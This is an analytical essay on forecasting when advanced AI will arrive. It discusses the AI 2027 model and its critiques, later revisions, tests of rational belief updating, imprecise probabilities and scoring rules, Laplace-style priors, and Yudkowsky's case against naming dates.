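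If the AI needs 12 doublings instead of 8, it must handle tasks 16 times as long, which adds 24 months under steady doubling but only about 9 on the superexponential curve. The same thing happens with the model's actual inputs, before any allowance for AI speeding up research. Lifland's required task length of 10 years is 80 times Jurkovic's 1.5 months, or more than six doublings. This delays the superhuman coder by 28 months under steady doubling but by only 8 on the superexponential curve, where the forecasters' large disagreement about what the AI must be able to do has little effect on the date.

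The assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last therefore matters more than the threshold. If the first doubling takes 6 months, 12 doublings take 43 months at 10%, compared with 55 months at 5% and 34 months at 15%. The original model gave no range for the 10%.

### titotal's critique and the reply

In June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist and the forum writer who had analysed the LEAP survey's 23%, published a long critique based on the model's code. Its main target was the superexponential curve. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the curve reaches an infinite time horizon after 45 months, whatever the starting point. A Reddit user had tested this by cutting the initial time horizon by a factor of 60 billion, from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, and the median moved only to 2035.

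titotal thought there was little reason to choose this curve over others. To show this, the critique fitted a different accelerating curve to METR's eleven data points. It also had three adjustable numbers and matched the data about as well, but in 2030 it gave a time horizon of a few months instead of an infinite one. Six curves that someone could defend, if they were allowed to explain away some of the data, gave dates for a superhuman coder from within a year to about ten years away, and one never got there.

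titotal also ran the model backwards. Its formula for AI speeding up research implied that progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022, while Jurkovic had put the benefit from AI tools at only 3–30%. Because the formula applied to every run, even the "exponential" runs grew faster than exponentially.

The second version, which the forecasters preferred, was supposed to start from progress on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research. They had fitted a curve to the RE-Bench scores, but titotal found that the simulation didn't use it. Instead, the forecasters had entered the date by hand, using ranges that differed from the curve's result. titotal first called the write-up false on this point, then withdrew the word because a table did list the hand-entered dates, but still thought readers would get the wrong impression. The group had also promoted a graph of the time-horizon trend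 that did not come from the model.

Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They paid titotal a $500 bounty, dropped one of their arguments for the superexponential curve, apologised for the graph, and agreed that the model might be better without RE-Bench. They defended the rest by arguing that some important influences on AI progress have no good data, and that leaving them out would also be a guess. They added that even someone who rejected the superexponential curve but accepted the model's other assumptions would get more than a 10% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. They also considered their model the best available, so they thought publishing it gave others something to improve on.

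The curve is hard to defend after this exchange, since Lifland agreed that the choice of function was "fairly arbitrary". An arbitrary curve with so much influence on the date can't support a forecast precise to the year. The case for publishing the model is stronger. titotal could find these faults only because the group had released its code, and it had also affected the group's own views. Lifland said that Kokotajlo had moved his median later, to 2028, in significant part because of the model.

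### How much does the mathematics contribute?

In *Scribble-based forecasting and AI 2027*, the blogger dynomight asked whether an AI timeline forecast needs a formal model. A forecaster can think hard and then make up a date, or make up a model and the numbers that go into it. The second forecast is harder to argue with, but it may contain just as much guesswork.

In dynomight's view, simulation is worth the effort when a system follows well-understood rules whose combined effects are too complex to work out in one's head. It suits the climate, for example, but not the number of countries with nuclear weapons, which would require simulating most of world politics. The time-horizon version of the *AI 2027* model meets neither condition. It has no separate variables for money, computing power or algorithms, and mostly extends one line on a graph.

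As an alternative, dynomight drew 50 plausible continuations of METR's data by hand and counted how many had reached each threshold by each year:

| Time horizon needed | Curves that got there by 2050 | Median date | 10% and 90% dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 94% | Early 2032 | Late 2028 and early 2039 |
| 1 year | 88% | Late 2034 | Mid-2029 and mid-2041 |
| 10 years | 54% | Late 2037 | Early 2029 and early 2045 |

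The dates in the bottom row must leave out the curves that never reach 10 years, because 90% of the curves can't have reached it by 2045 if only 54% do by 2050. With those curves included, the median would fall after 2045 instead of in 2037. Drawing curves by hand also introduces a bias, because a person who has drawn one very steep line may feel silly drawing nine more like it, even if they think that future is quite likely.

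The exercise still supports dynomight's main point. Anyone can see the assumptions behind the 50 lines, but titotal needed the code and some algebra to find those behind the superexponential curve. Cotra's model does better on dynomight's test than the *AI 2027* model because it combines several growth rates that people can measure separately, and few people can work out the combined effect of those rates over thirty years in their heads.

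### Four revisions in a year

The AI Futures Project has since revised its model repeatedly, and its forecasts have moved both earlier and later. In December 2025 it released a new model in which full automation of coding arrives three to five years later than in the old one, largely because AI speeds up research less before that point. The speed-up was one of the parts of the old model that titotal had criticised. Removing it from that model's preferred version had delayed Lifland's median by four years.

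Progress during 2025 was also less dramatic than some people had expected. Greenblatt had thought time horizons might reach eight hours by August (*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, 2025). They were doubling about every 135 days, compared with every 185 days in 2024, but there was no very large jump.

The December model still relied on time horizons. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) considers revenue as an alternative. The leading AI companies were earning about $20 billion a year, and if that revenue grew 4.1-fold a year, it would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The group gave this extrapolation some weight, but did not know what level of revenue would correspond to AGI.

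By April 2026 the forecasts were moving earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR had improved its test, and newly tested models had continued the fast trend, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

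Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This threefold cut removes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months at four months per doubling. So a sizeable part of his revision came from his impression of one model, even though that impression entered the same equations as the measurements.

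In August the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts slightly earlier and added two new methods. One extended revenue. The other, which the group preferred, used "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. The simplest form of this method assumes that the uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The wait is then

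5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months,

which gives May 2028. The answer depends heavily on the current uplift, and the evidence on that conflicted:

| Current uplift | Basis | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study, which METR thought biased downwards | 44 months | Spring 2030 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | 21 months | Spring 2028 |
| 4 | Average in a survey of Anthropic's staff | 13 months | Autumn 2027 |

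Kokotajlo grew more confident because time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave nearly the same date. But he had chosen the inputs for all three, and the group acknowledged that its existing views might have influenced such choices. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be. His colleagues also adjusted the model's results. Brendan Halstead thought its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was overconfident and lowered it to 60%. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for undiscovered mistakes, as he had done with the *AI 2027* model. That model had given December 2028 for a superhuman coder, while he had given 2030, and in August he thought his own date had been better.

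The August update also made clear that the forecasts assumed AI would advance as fast as technically feasible. Before that, the forecasters had not agreed whether to account for governments slowing it down. Such a change in assumptions can make a forecast date earlier even if no one has learned anything new about AI.

The largest revision came in November. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, which was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. All the forecasters now expected AI that could replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, whereas in August Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving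 before 2029.

They checked this with several simple extrapolations. One, based on how good AI was at choosing which experiments to run, gave July or September 2027. Another used Anthropic's figures on how much of its research was automated and gave late 2027. A third, based on how much faster staff reported working, gave mid-2028. The group also kept only the simulated futures from its own model in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026, and the median date in those futures was February 2027.

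The February date deserves the least trust. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive in the group, fewer than 4% of the simulations had reached such a speed-up by November, so the date comes from a small and unusual set of runs. The model's makers also now think it was wrong, though they have not settled why. The simple extrapolations are more persuasive, although they too depend on recent estimates and on what staff said about their own work. The forecasting group Sentinel similarly moved its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to a November report by Nextgov/FCW.

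### When changing a forecast is a bad sign

A forecaster who never changed a date would be ignoring evidence, so revisions alone do not discredit a forecast. They are a bad sign if the forecaster could have predicted them. Suppose someone gives AGI a 50% chance by 2030 but expects next month's news to raise this to 60% on average. She should already say 60%. A coherent forecaster may expect to change her mind, but the possible increases and decreases, weighted by their probabilities, must cancel out.

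The date can still be more likely to move later than earlier, even if its average change is zero. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening at the end of each year, so the average wait is 10 years. After one year, there is a 90% chance that it hasn't happened and the expected date moves a year later. There is a 10% chance that it has happened, nine years ahead of the expected date. The average change is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9, which is zero. A forecaster whose date slips a little in most quiet years may therefore be coherent.

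The size of a forecaster's changes can also be tested. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) measure the movement of a probability p as the sum of its squared changes, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a forecaster who updates correctly, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

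Their example is a person waiting to see whether two coin tosses will both come up heads. She starts at 25%, so her uncertainty is 3/16. If the first toss is tails, she drops to 0%, for a movement of 1/16. If it is heads, she rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so her average movement is 3/16, the same as her initial uncertainty. Someone whose probability keeps swinging without settling will exceed this amount. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found that their forecasts moved about 20% too much on average.

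For dates, the test works only if the forecaster has also stated a spread, because an expected date, unlike a probability, isn't confined between 0 and 1. It can move by decades and still be coherent if the range of possible dates is wide enough. On average, the squared movements of the expected date should add up to the fall in the forecast's variance (the square of its standard deviation).

Kokotajlo's published medians allow a rough version of this test, which treats the medians as expected dates and his lopsided distribution as a bell curve. His 80% interval in early 2026 ran from 2027 to after 2050. That is at least 23 years, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 9 years and a variance of about 80. Since *AI 2027* came out, his median for AI that matches top experts has moved later by about two and a half years, then earlier by a year and a half, and then earlier again in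 November. If the last move was also about a year and a half, the squares of the three moves add up to roughly 11. This is far below 80, so his changes of mind are well within the uncertainty he had stated.

If a reader took "2030" to mean "2030, give or take a year", the same movements would be about eleven times too large, because a standard deviation of one year gives a variance of 1. The medians summarised a very wide forecast reasonably well, but they were not stable enough to distinguish one year from the next.

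The three moves earlier in 2026 don't show that the group was reacting too slowly. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, three in a row would still go the same way a quarter of the time. The 4% is more troubling, because the model had given that probability to something that METR's estimate implied less than three months later. One such surprise could be bad luck, and METR's estimate may be too high. But in December 2025 a change of assumptions had already moved the model's date by three to five years. Drawing inputs at random from ranges can't capture that kind of uncertainty, because every run uses the same equations.

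## Should a forecaster give one probability or a range?

A forecaster may find that one plausible equation gives AGI a 30% chance by 2030 and another gives it 50%. She can average the two curves and publish a single probability for each year, or keep both and publish a range. Some philosophers and forecasters think the range is more honest when the evidence is thin. Others reply that she will have to settle on a single number anyway when she acts, and that a range makes her harder to hold to account.

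### Wide forecasts and imprecise ones

A range of probabilities expresses a different kind of doubt from a wide spread of dates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates the difference with Daniel Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The chance of drawing red is exactly one in three, although nobody knows which marble will come out. The chance of drawing blue could be anything from zero to two in three.

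Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities can justify both preferences, because the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the opposite. These people seem to be avoiding the bets whose chances they don't know.

An imprecise probability represents a forecaster's belief by a set of probability distributions instead of one. The encyclopedia compares the set to a committee whose members each have a complete and exact opinion. When evidence arrives, each member updates separately. For an AI timeline, each member's opinion is a cumulative distribution, a curve that gives the probability of transformative AI by each date. The spread of a single curve shows how unsure the forecaster is about the date, and the gap between the curves shows how unsure she is about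 the probabilities.

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher who took part in the online debate about the *AI 2027* model, advised forecasters not to publish distributions more precise than their reasons support. In his example, a modeller is unsure whether a median should be 40 or 50. If she has no reason to favour either, or can't weigh the reasons on each side against each other, he would have her include the whole range from 40 to 50.

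Suppose the number is years until AGI, and the chance of arrival is the same every year. A curve with median m then has the form F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m), which gives these forecasts:

| | Median of 40 years | Median of 50 years | Forecast that includes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 6 | 8 | 6–8 |
| Chance within 20 years | 29% | 24% | 24–29% |
| Years until a 90% chance | 133 | 166 | 133–166 |

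Both curves are very wide, with 80% intervals of more than a century, but the forecast is only slightly imprecise because the curves differ by five percentage points at 20 years. Narrow curves can also produce a very imprecise forecast, as when a forecaster can't choose between a model that puts AGI between 2029 and 2031 and another that puts it between 2045 and 2050.

Widening a single curve doesn't answer DiGiovanni's objection, because the curve still gives one exact probability for each date. Kokotajlo's 80% interval in early 2026 ran from 2027 to after 2050, but his curve still gave exactly 50% for 2030. Ord's argument for broad timelines likewise supports one wide curve rather than several curves.

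DiGiovanni trusts his impression that AI is moving too fast for a median of 2060 to be reasonable. He thinks the range should widen gradually as events become less like those people have learned to forecast, but admits he has no exact rule for how wide it should be. If nothing favours 40 over 50, perhaps nothing favours 50 over 55 either, and the forecaster must stop somewhere. The ends of her range may then be as arbitrary as the median she declined to give. Arbitrary ends do less harm, though, because readers are less likely to plan around them than around a single date.

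### Does a probability need a justification?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more sweeping objection in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a forecaster can convince a sceptic only by pointing to similar past events, by deriving the probability from a trustworthy theory, or by having a good record on comparable questions. Car insurers, for example, have data on thousands of similar drivers, and astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining counts of small impacts with physics. Narayanan and Kapoor find nothing comparable for human extinction caused by AI, and conclude that governments should not base policy on such estimates.

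They also point to how much forecasters disagree. In the XPT, a 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of superforecasters put it too close to zero to be visible on the published graph. These two groups differed by a factor of at least 100, even after months of trying to persuade each other.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about extinction, and only part of it applies to dates. Their demand for similar past events is easier to meet for dates, because a forecaster can look at how long other ambitious technologies took, or extend measured trends in computing power and AI performance. They also accept that similarity is a matter of degree. In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) mention the view that all events are unique in some way, depending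 on the class of events they are compared with. If uniqueness alone ruled out probabilities, it would also rule out the forecasts of elections and wars on which superforecasters have done well.

The objection about theory applies fully to dates. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise models that assume AGI needs about as much computation as the brain, because such assumptions are much shakier than those behind asteroid forecasts. Newer growth rates were enough to move the median of Davidson's updated biological-anchors model from 2043 to 2030, which supports the criticism.

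Their argument about track records depends on how small the probabilities are. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts under a logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score, to be 95% sure that the other forecaster would get the better score.

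These totals are so large partly because the two people forecast different events, so luck in which questions each person gets outweighs the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, a rough calculation suggests the total for the Brier score would fall to about 80,000, or about 800 if every event had less than a 1% chance. Testing forecasts of extinction this way would still be very hard, but it would be possible in principle to detect people who exaggerate rare risks.

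This problem mainly affects the earliest part of an AI timeline, because the later probabilities are much larger. A 2016 respondent who gave full automation a 0.01% chance within 20 years made the kind of claim that Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can check. A 40% chance by 2035 is easier to compare with the forecaster's record on other questions, although good benchmark forecasts have not yet shown whose AGI dates to trust. Disagreement about dates was also smaller in the XPT, where the two groups' medians for advanced AI were 14 years apart.

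Even where the argument applies, its conclusion covers only public policy. Narayanan and Kapoor think a government must be able to justify burdensome restrictions to the people subject to them, but they accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. A person can use a forecast to choose a career even if it is too uncertain to be a good basis for a law.

### A prior that seems to need no judgement

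A forecaster could avoid arbitrary guesses by starting from a formula that uses almost no information about AI. The classic choice is Laplace's rule of succession. After n attempts without a success, it gives the next attempt a 1/(n + 2) chance of succeeding, as if the forecaster had seen one success and one failure before the first attempt.

In Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), each year since the Dartmouth conference of 1956, the usual starting point of AI research, counts as a failed attempt at AGI. By 2021 there had been 65 failures, so the chance of success in the next year was 1/67, or about 1.5%. The chance of failing for the next 20 years was

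66/67 × 67/68 × … × 85/86 = 66/86,

which leaves about a 23% chance of AGI within 20 years. Five more years of failure would lower this only to 22%. The formula uses nothing except the absence of AGI, so it gives the same answer whether AI can barely play chess or can prove the Riemann hypothesis.

The rule is less neutral than it appears, because its result depends on the inputs. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson found that it gave AGI a 20% chance by 2036 if he counted from 1956. Counting from the industrial revolution gave 7%, and counting from 2000, around when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable, gave 43%. The result also ranged from 14% to 71% depending on how he defined an attempt. The 71% came from counting researchers' work instead of calendar years.

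The length of the calendar unit matters much less for forecasts made now than for those made in 1956. In 1956, the rule would have given AGI a 99% chance within ten years if each attempt lasted a month, 91% if it lasted a year and 83% if it lasted two years. After 65 years of failure, monthly attempts give 23.5% for the next 20 years and yearly attempts give 23.3%. Defining attempts by research effort instead of calendar time can still matter, because effort grows. If the number of researchers rises quickly, the next decade will contain a large share of all the attempts ever made, larger than its share of the calendar time.

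Those absurdly high chances for the 1950s and 1960s show the rule's main fault, which is that it gives the very first attempt a 50% chance. Davidson replaced this with a lower figure, drawing on how long other ambitious projects had taken. One of his comparisons was a list of 11 scientific and technological advances, with a median completion time of 75 years. He called the result a semi-informative prior. If the first year's chance is 1/N and there have been n failures, his simplest version gives the next k years a chance of

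k / (N + n + k − 1).

His central choice was N = 300. With 64 failures by 2020 and 16 years left until the end of 2036, this gives 16/379, or about 4%. He found N = 100 and N = 1,000 plausible too, and also tried other definitions of an attempt:

| What counts as an attempt | N = 1,000 | N = 300 | N = 100 | N = 100, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
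| 1% more research in total | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computation in the largest AI system | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

(All figures are chances of AGI by the end of 2036. N describes the first calendar year, and Davidson converted it for the other two rows.)

Davidson then combined the versions, giving some weight to the possibility that AGI can't be built, and got a central estimate of 8%. Other inputs he found plausible gave anything from 1% to 18%. He chose the weights by intuition, so the 8% depends on his judgement as well as the formula. Someone who favours imprecise probabilities would keep the whole range.

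The range affects what one can conclude. Karnofsky argued in *Forecasting transformative AI* that, given Davidson's results, claims of transformative AI this century don't face an enormous burden of proof, and that a well-researched date can be credible despite a lot of guesswork. Karnofsky's own estimates were more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060. His 2036 estimate is close to Davidson's 8% but more than ten times the 1% at the low end of Davidson's range, so a sceptic who starts from the low end could reasonably ask for much more evidence.

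New evidence can widen the range. Suppose AI's achievements since 2021 are 20 times as likely if AGI is coming by 2036 as they are if it isn't. A range of 1% to 18% would then become 17% to 81%, and an estimate of 8% would become 63%. If the achievements were 500 times as likely, the range would be 83% to 99%, and the starting estimate would matter much less. But forecasters also disagree about the strength of the evidence, which widens the range again.

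A forecaster who starts with too wide a range may also be unable to learn from evidence. If she starts with every probability from 0% to 100%, ordinary evidence leaves her range unchanged, however strongly it favours one side, because some of the distributions she starts with are always extreme enough to outweigh it. Philosophers call this belief inertia. To avoid it, a forecaster who gives a range has to rule out some opinions before looking at the evidence, as one who gives a single probability does.

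### Do the extra digits carry information?

Lifland defended intuitive estimates in the debate about *AI 2027*. He agreed that nobody could determine the model's inputs precisely, but said that forecasts with intuitive inputs are common and often useful in intelligence analysis, superforecasting and prediction markets. He thought publishing such forecasts would make the reasoning clearer than a vague justification with no model would. DiGiovanni replied that feedback has trained people's intuitions in those fields, while AGI forecasters get very little feedback.

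The best evidence on whether intuitive numbers deserve their precision comes from geopolitics. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people had made on 380 questions between 2011 and 2015. The questions included whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a given date. The researchers divided the scale from 0% to 100% into a few bins and moved every forecast to the middle of its bin. If the forecasters' finer distinctions had been noise, this would have left their Brier scores about the same, or even improved them by removing overconfidence. Instead, the scores got worse:

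| Forecasters | Seven bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained people working alone | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15% |
| Everyone | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Superforecasters | 40.4% | 236% | 562% |

(The figures are average increases in the Brier score from rounding to equal bins. The 1.9% was not statistically significant.)

Superforecasters' losses look enormous partly because their scores were already so good. Someone who gives a 1% chance to an event that doesn't happen has a squared error of 0.0001. Rounding to seven bins turns the 1% into about 7%, which makes the error roughly 50 times as large. Superforecasters' median losses were smaller, at 10%, 55% and 142%.

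Precision mattered much less near the middle of the probability scale. Rounding superforecasters' forecasts into seven bins made the most extreme ones 86% worse on average, but made those between 43% and 56% only 1.8% worse. AI timelines depend heavily on this middle region, which contains the median date.

Rounding a probability slightly also has little effect on the expected Brier score. If the true probability is p and someone reports q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (p − q)². When the truth is 27%, reporting 30% adds 0.0009 to an expected score of 0.197, making it less than half a percent worse. A commenter on the forum post *Precision of Sets of Forecasts* pointed out that most methods of scoring, combining or acting on forecasts treat 39.845% almost exactly like 40%.

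Friedman and colleagues also estimated how coarsely each person's forecasts could be rounded before accuracy detectably fell. For superforecasters, the average limit was 11.3 bins, each about nine percentage points wide. The method was deliberately conservative, so their real precision may have been finer. Kokotajlo's early-2026 curve rises nine points in about one year around 2030 and in about three years in the mid-2030s. An AGI forecaster with a superforecaster's skill might therefore distinguish 2030 from 2031, but probably not 2034 from 2035.

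Probably nobody has this skill for AGI. People in the study made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, and a ten-year forecast looks about 48 times as far ahead. Precision helped at all the time horizons in the data, but the researchers acknowledge that they can't tell from this whether it also helps over several years. Precision helped people more if they had answered many questions, worked in a team or taken an hour of training in probability. Education and numerical ability made no clear difference. These results suggest that precision comes largely from practice, which nobody has had with a series of AGI dates.

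The study is good evidence for making precise forecasts of next year's benchmark scores or company revenues, where forecasters get regular feedback. But it gives little reason to believe that a forecast of 27% for AGI by 2035 is better than one of 30%.

It also doesn't test imprecise probabilities. Every rounded forecast was still a single number, whereas a forecaster who reports 20–50% isn't claiming that the answer is 35%. The results are a stronger argument against vague words. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the plan about a 30% chance of success, but wrote to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", which he took as encouragement. A range of 20–40% would have avoided the misunderstanding about as well as 30%.

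### The two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational person would never have imprecise probabilities. He begins with a case that seems to favour them. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. A range such as 10–80% seems a more reasonable estimate of the chance that the next object will be toothpaste than any exact number.

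Elga then offers two bets on some claim H, one straight after the other. The person knows in advance that both are coming and that her opinion of H won't change in between. Suppose her range for H is 10–80%:

| Choice | If H is true | If H is false | Expected gain over her range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A only | −$10 | +$15 | −$5 to +$12.50 |
| Bet B only | +$15 | −$10 | −$7.50 to +$10 |
| Both bets | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 |
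| Neither bet | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Taken separately, each bet looks good at one end of her range and bad at the other, so refusing it seems reasonable. But if she refuses both, she passes up the $5 that taking both would guarantee. Someone with an exact probability would always accept at least one, because bet A is attractive below 60% and bet B above 40%.

If H is "AGI arrives by 2035", a funder might turn down a project that does good only if AGI arrives after 2035, and then turn down another that does good only if it arrives by then, even though supporting both would certainly have done some good.

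The funder could avoid this problem by always using the middle of the range, here 45%. Elga objects that this defeats the purpose of having a range, because evidence too weak to justify believing the chance is exactly 45% is also too weak to justify betting as if it were.

Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise beliefs can make reasonable sequences of choices. For example, a person can compare whole plans before the first bet. Refusing both bets is worse than accepting both whatever happens, so she rules that plan out and picks one of the other three. If she refuses bet A, she has to remember that she did so as part of a plan to accept bet B, because if she considers B afresh, her beliefs permit her to refuse it too.

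According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other philosophers found a decision rule for imprecise beliefs that forbids refusing both bets, and Elga acknowledged this in a correction. Bradley and Steele think this rule gives strange advice in other cases, and that a rule can legitimately allow someone to refuse both bets. The encyclopedia adds that bad decision rules would not prove the beliefs unreasonable. For example, a person may be unable to rank two careers and still have an accurate view of both.

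Planning ahead seems a sufficient answer to Elga's argument for most forecasters and funders, who can consider their choices together. The argument also gives only limited support to a precise AI timeline, because Elga claims that a rational person has some exact probability but allows that the same evidence might permit several. Two forecasters who put the chance of AGI by 2035 at 27% and 45% might both meet his standard, so he has not shown that readers should treat either number as more than one acceptable opinion.

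### The problem of scoring a range

A more practical objection to ranges is that nobody can score them properly. The Brier score is strictly proper, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the probability she believes. In 2012, Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved that no continuous scoring rule that gives a single number is strictly proper for forecasts with a lower and an upper probability. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, use a slightly more general version of the proof to argue that two popular ideas conflict: that rational beliefs are those that come closest to the truth, and that rational beliefs can be imprecise.

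A small example shows why the scoring fails. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability of 20–50%, and the rule gives her the same penalty as someone who reports 35%, which is 0.4225 if the event happens and 0.1225 if it doesn't. She has no reason to report her range, since reporting 35% would score the same. If the rule adds an extra penalty for the range, she scores better by reporting 35% instead.

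Suppose instead that we reward her honesty by cutting both penalties by 0.02. Then a colleague who believes exactly 35% will pretend to have a range, because doing so lowers his expected penalty from 0.2275 to 0.2075. With more complicated penalties, too, either some exact forecast does at least as well as the range whatever happens, or someone with an exact belief gains by reporting the range.

Forecasters can still check the usual 80% intervals for dates, because about 80% of those intervals should contain the outcome. A range of probabilities has no such target. A forecaster who says "between 1% and 99%" about everything will never be clearly wrong, and any single score that penalises this also gives honest forecasters a reason to hide their doubts.

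Ranges also make it harder to learn from the outcome. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10–80% chance of AGI by 2035 and a sceptic gives 5%. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, the forecaster can point to the low end of the range, where the evidence favours the sceptic by only 0.95/0.9, or about 1.1 to 1. At the high end, it favours the sceptic by 0.95/0.2, or nearly 5 to 1.

*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) argues that the proofs leave out the person who will use the forecast to make a decision. It tries to get around the proofs by designing scoring rules that include that person. This might work for a forecaster who advises one client, but a published AI timeline has many readers who will use it for different decisions.

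For now, a forecaster who wants to be candid and accountable can publish a range and commit to one number inside it for scoring, such as "20–50% by 2035, scored as 35%". DiGiovanni worries that a precise forecast given only as an illustration will mislead readers, so the forecaster would need to explain that the evidence doesn't favour 35% over nearby numbers. The score would then test the 35% but not the width of the range. This matters less for AGI than it would for elections, because a single arrival date couldn't show whether a forecaster was well calibrated even if she gave exact probabilities.

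## Does publishing a date do more good than harm?

A forecaster who has settled on a number or a range can still keep it private. Publishing it might push two governments into a race even if it is accurate, or prompt useful preparations even if it is wrong. People have argued about these effects for years, but hardly anyone has measured them.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about advanced AI since the 1990s, refuses to give a date. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an imagined conversation with AI forecasters, Yudkowsky (2021) wrote, "I consider naming particular years to be a cognitively harmful sort of activity." He feared that if he began to rely on probabilities he had stated, they would be worse than his intuitions. He had also found AI timelines bad for his mental health, and worried that other people might cope less well.

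Yudkowsky argues from history that people sometimes foresee an invention but almost never its date. Some predicted nuclear weapons and aeroplanes correctly, but two years before each arrived, other people thought it was 50 years away, and some enthusiasts had expected it decades too early. He considers AGI predictable in the same limited way. Available computing power keeps rising, and growing knowledge keeps reducing the amount AGI would need, so there must eventually be enough. To say when, a forecaster would have to know how fast knowledge will grow and how much computing power AGI would need at each stage. Forecasters concentrate on the growth of computing power because only that is easy to graph. Yudkowsky advised people to plan for no more than two years' warning.

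Eliezer Yudkowsky thought careful caveats could make things worse, because a long report full of alternative calculations gives its conclusion more authority. Cotra's median of 2050, exactly 30 years away in 2020, also fits a rule he credits to the writer Charles Platt, that AI forecasts always put strong AI 30 years in the future.

Platt's rule no longer holds, since the 2023 survey's date for HLMI was 24 years away and Daniel Kokotajlo's median in early 2026 was only about five years away. Yudkowsky's historical examples are selective, because famous surprises can't show how often forecasts fail in general. They count against people who named one confident date, but someone who had given powered flight a 10% chance within two years would not have looked foolish when it arrived.

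Even the essay's opening example is in dispute. It says Moravec expected human-level AI around 2010. Readers replied that 2010 was his date for a supercomputer with enough computing power, and that his 1988 book has a passage on "human equivalence in 40 years", which points to 2028. One reader who checked the book thought this passage was also about hardware. If 2028 was Moravec's date for AI itself, it is too early to call his forecast wrong, though it is one of the best-known failures in AI forecasting. Either way, more than 30 years later, people still disagree about which event his dates referred to, which is a good argument for caution.

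Yudkowsky objects to some dates more than others. He approved of how the writer Vernor Vinge phrased his forecast in 1993, when Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

### Critics who give no number

Yudkowsky said that his behaviour implied a median well before 2050, and that Cotra's forecast was too late. One reader thought it bad manners to deride other people's clear predictions without having published any. Another replied that "well before 2050" was clear enough, and implied a median of about 2040. The second reader is right that Yudkowsky took a position, and forecasts have since moved in his direction. But it is hard to say how much credit he deserves, because his words would fit a median of either 2030 or 2045, which were 9 and 24 years away at the time.

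Critics and companies that give no number can't be proved wrong by events. At a New York City Council hearing in October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta could not quantify the worst-case risk from AI, according to Stan (2026) in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*.

Yudkowsky's own past supports publishing. In 1999, as a teenager, he called 2020 the most realistic date for an AI that improves itself beyond human level, and he expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. He thinks it helped him that these forecasts were noticeably wrong, and that he had not protected himself with a dignified, very wide probability distribution.

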